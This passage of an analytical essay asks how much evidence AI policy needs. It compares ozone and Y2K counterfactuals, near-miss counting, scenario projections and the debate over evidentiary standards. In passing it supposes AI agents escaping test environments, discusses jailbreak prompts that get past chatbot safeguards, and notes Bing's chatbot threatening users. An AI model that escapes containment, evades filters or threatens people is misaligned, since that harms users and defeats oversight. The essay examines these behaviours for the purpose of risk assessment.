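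The first run tests the chemistry, which laboratory experiments also support. Nobody could test the assumption about production. Chipperfield and colleagues think it unlikely that emissions would have kept growing unchecked until the middle of this century, because governments would have acted as the damage mounted. This doubt matters little for the 2013 estimates, a lot for the 2065 estimates, and even more for the newer simulations of end-of-century rainfall changes in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone*, a United Nations panel's update.

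The two studies also use different counterfactuals. Newman and colleagues start in 1974 and imagine that nobody discovered the danger, so their result includes the effect of the late-1970s bans on CFC spray cans. Chipperfield and colleagues remove only what happened after 1987.

Scientists didn't have a reliable model of ozone loss from the start. They foresaw a threat in the 1970s, but it proved "far worse than forecast" by the mid-1980s, when the Antarctic hole appeared (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*). Later simulations were credible partly because some of the disaster had already happened and researchers could study it.

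The year 2000 problem is a harder case. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Engineers could confirm that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching a program fail. The repairs also missed some errors. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of about 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

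Critics of Y2K spending, including the economist John Quiggin, note that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent comparatively little and had few serious failures, as did many small firms and schools. This is evidence against the claim that unprepared countries faced collapse. But some of those countries depended less on computers, and all of them could use software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers, so the comparison makes the repairs look less useful than they were.

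The ozone counterfactual is firmer because it involves a few gases that scientists can measure and that behave the same way with or without a treaty. Simulating the year 2000 without the repairs would require predicting how failures in millions of different systems would combine and how quickly people would fix them, and nobody had a tested model of that. Most AI disasters would also depend on how people respond. Researchers can switch off a safeguard in an isolated test and see whether an AI system does something dangerous, but like setting a computer's clock forward to 2000, this doesn't show how much damage would follow outside the test.

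### Near misses and intermediate steps

Because disasters are too rare to count, evaluators look for related events that happen more often. One option is to count near misses, events that could have led to a disaster but didn't:

disasters a year = near misses a year × share that become disasters

Suppose AI agents escape from their test environments 40 times a year, and one escape in 1,000 causes a disaster. The expected rate is 0.04 disasters a year. If a new safeguard halves the number of escapes and the share that cause disasters stays the same, the rate falls to 0.02. But if the safeguard stops only clumsy escapes that would never have caused a disaster, the share rises to one in 500, and the rate is still 0.04. An evaluator could detect the fall from 40 escapes to 20 within two years, but couldn't measure the share without waiting for disasters. Recording how many other safeguards stood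 between each escape and serious damage would help to estimate it.

Older high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for AI. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. Near-miss counts would also have the same reporting problems as other incident counts. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. Near misses can also prompt new safety work, so a fall in the count after a bad year may have several causes.

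Researchers can also measure one step on the way to a disaster. To make a biological weapon with an AI model's help, an attacker would have to get usable instructions and then carry them out. Suppose that in a trial, 20 percent of novices get usable instructions from a model without a safeguard and 5 percent from the same model with it. If the later steps are as hard as before, the safeguard cuts the risk from novices by three-quarters. If half of all novices would instead use an equally helpful, unprotected model that anyone can download, 12.5 percent would still get usable instructions, and the risk would fall by three-eighths.

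The rule of three applies to these tests too. If testers try 300 times to get past a filter and always fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 1 percent per attempt. At that rate, 100 of 10,000 real attempts a year might succeed. Attackers also tell one another what works, so one success can lead to many more.

An intermediate measure is most useful when researchers understand its link to the harm. Chlorine in the atmosphere was a good measure for ozone loss. It peaked in 1993, long before the ozone layer could recover, and scientists knew from the chemistry that less chlorine would mean less ozone destruction. For most AI risks, nobody knows how much a given improvement in a test score lowers the chance of a disaster.

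### The projection for 2030

Researchers try to fill this gap with scenario models, which calculate what might happen under different policies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends using these models, along with historical comparisons, as evidence about harms that nobody has observed. It gives the example that we don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and models of AI regulation have no comparable basis.

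Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, projected the monthly number of incidents and hazards in an OECD database that draws on news reports. The database had about 20 a month in 2018 and more than 500 by late 2023. The researchers used data up to October 2024 to project three scenarios. With unchecked adoption of AI, the count could pass 2,500 a month by 2030. With moderate growth it would reach about 1,000, which the researchers take as a sign that regulation can slow the increase. With strong oversight it would decline after 2025.

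The researchers used exponential smoothing, which extends a series from its own past values and gives recent ones more weight. They describe no estimate of how regulation affects incidents, so the policy labels are assumptions about which curve each policy would produce. The forecasts therefore don't show that regulation would prevent 1,500 incidents a month.

A simpler calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 600 incidents a month now. If the number grows by 33 percent a year, there will be about 2,500 a month after five years. An analyst who assumes, without evidence from the data, that regulation cuts growth to 11 percent will project about 1,000 and conclude that regulation prevents 1,500 incidents a month. Assuming a cut to 25 percent, also without evidence from the data, lowers that estimate to about 670.

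Cebrian and colleagues come closer to evidence by studying jailbreak prompts, messages that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. They used a collection of more than 1,400 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The number fell after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023, and the researchers contrast this with a projection in which it kept rising. The update may well have helped, but users could also have lost interest or started sharing prompts in private, and the projection assumes that neither would have happened.

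The rest of their paper simulates how a regulator might handle more reports than it has time to read. The simulation can't show that oversight works, because it assumes that dealing with a report makes similar problems rarer. It is better suited to comparing ways of prioritizing reports. For example, when the simulated regulator put the most serious reports first, it dealt with more damaging problems but neglected some that ordinary users had raised.

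### How much evidence should policy require?

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy worry that governments may act too late if they wait for a disaster, or burden people needlessly if they act on a forecast. In a 2024 article, the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard. They want research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

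In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group urged policymakers to generate evidence in the meantime by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. They also support stronger defences where the danger is clear even without AI, as in cybersecurity.

Casper and colleagues, responding to the 2024 article, warn that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering evidence. Companies choose what to reveal; Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on disasters without precedent. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies exploited such gaps by calling for more research whenever governments considered acting.

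The source of the evidence also matters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that in public comments on US federal AI policy, universities, government bodies and civil society groups contributed more research and legal citations than other commenters. Companies therefore don't seem to dominate the research that reaches regulators through these comments, but they still control most of the data about their own products.

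Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 goals, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully met nine of these goals and the United States one. California's SB 53 has since added incident reporting.

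The two groups agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both want disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting, and both cite tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings about the misuse of uncertainty. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring too many companies to register "practically negligible". That is plausible if registering only takes a short form, but less plausible for all 15 goals together if a small safety team has to do the paperwork.

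People with different estimates of the risk disagree more about costly restrictions. Suppose a limit on releasing new models would cost $1 billion a year and halve the risk of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the limit prevents an average of $5 billion of damage a year and is worth its cost. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it prevents an average of only $500 million, which is less than it costs. Ten years without a disaster would be likely in either case, with a probability of 90 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower, so a government that waited for the record to show which estimate was right could wait for centuries. Tests of the individual steps toward a disaster, such as whether novices can get usable instructions, could narrow the range of estimates much sooner.
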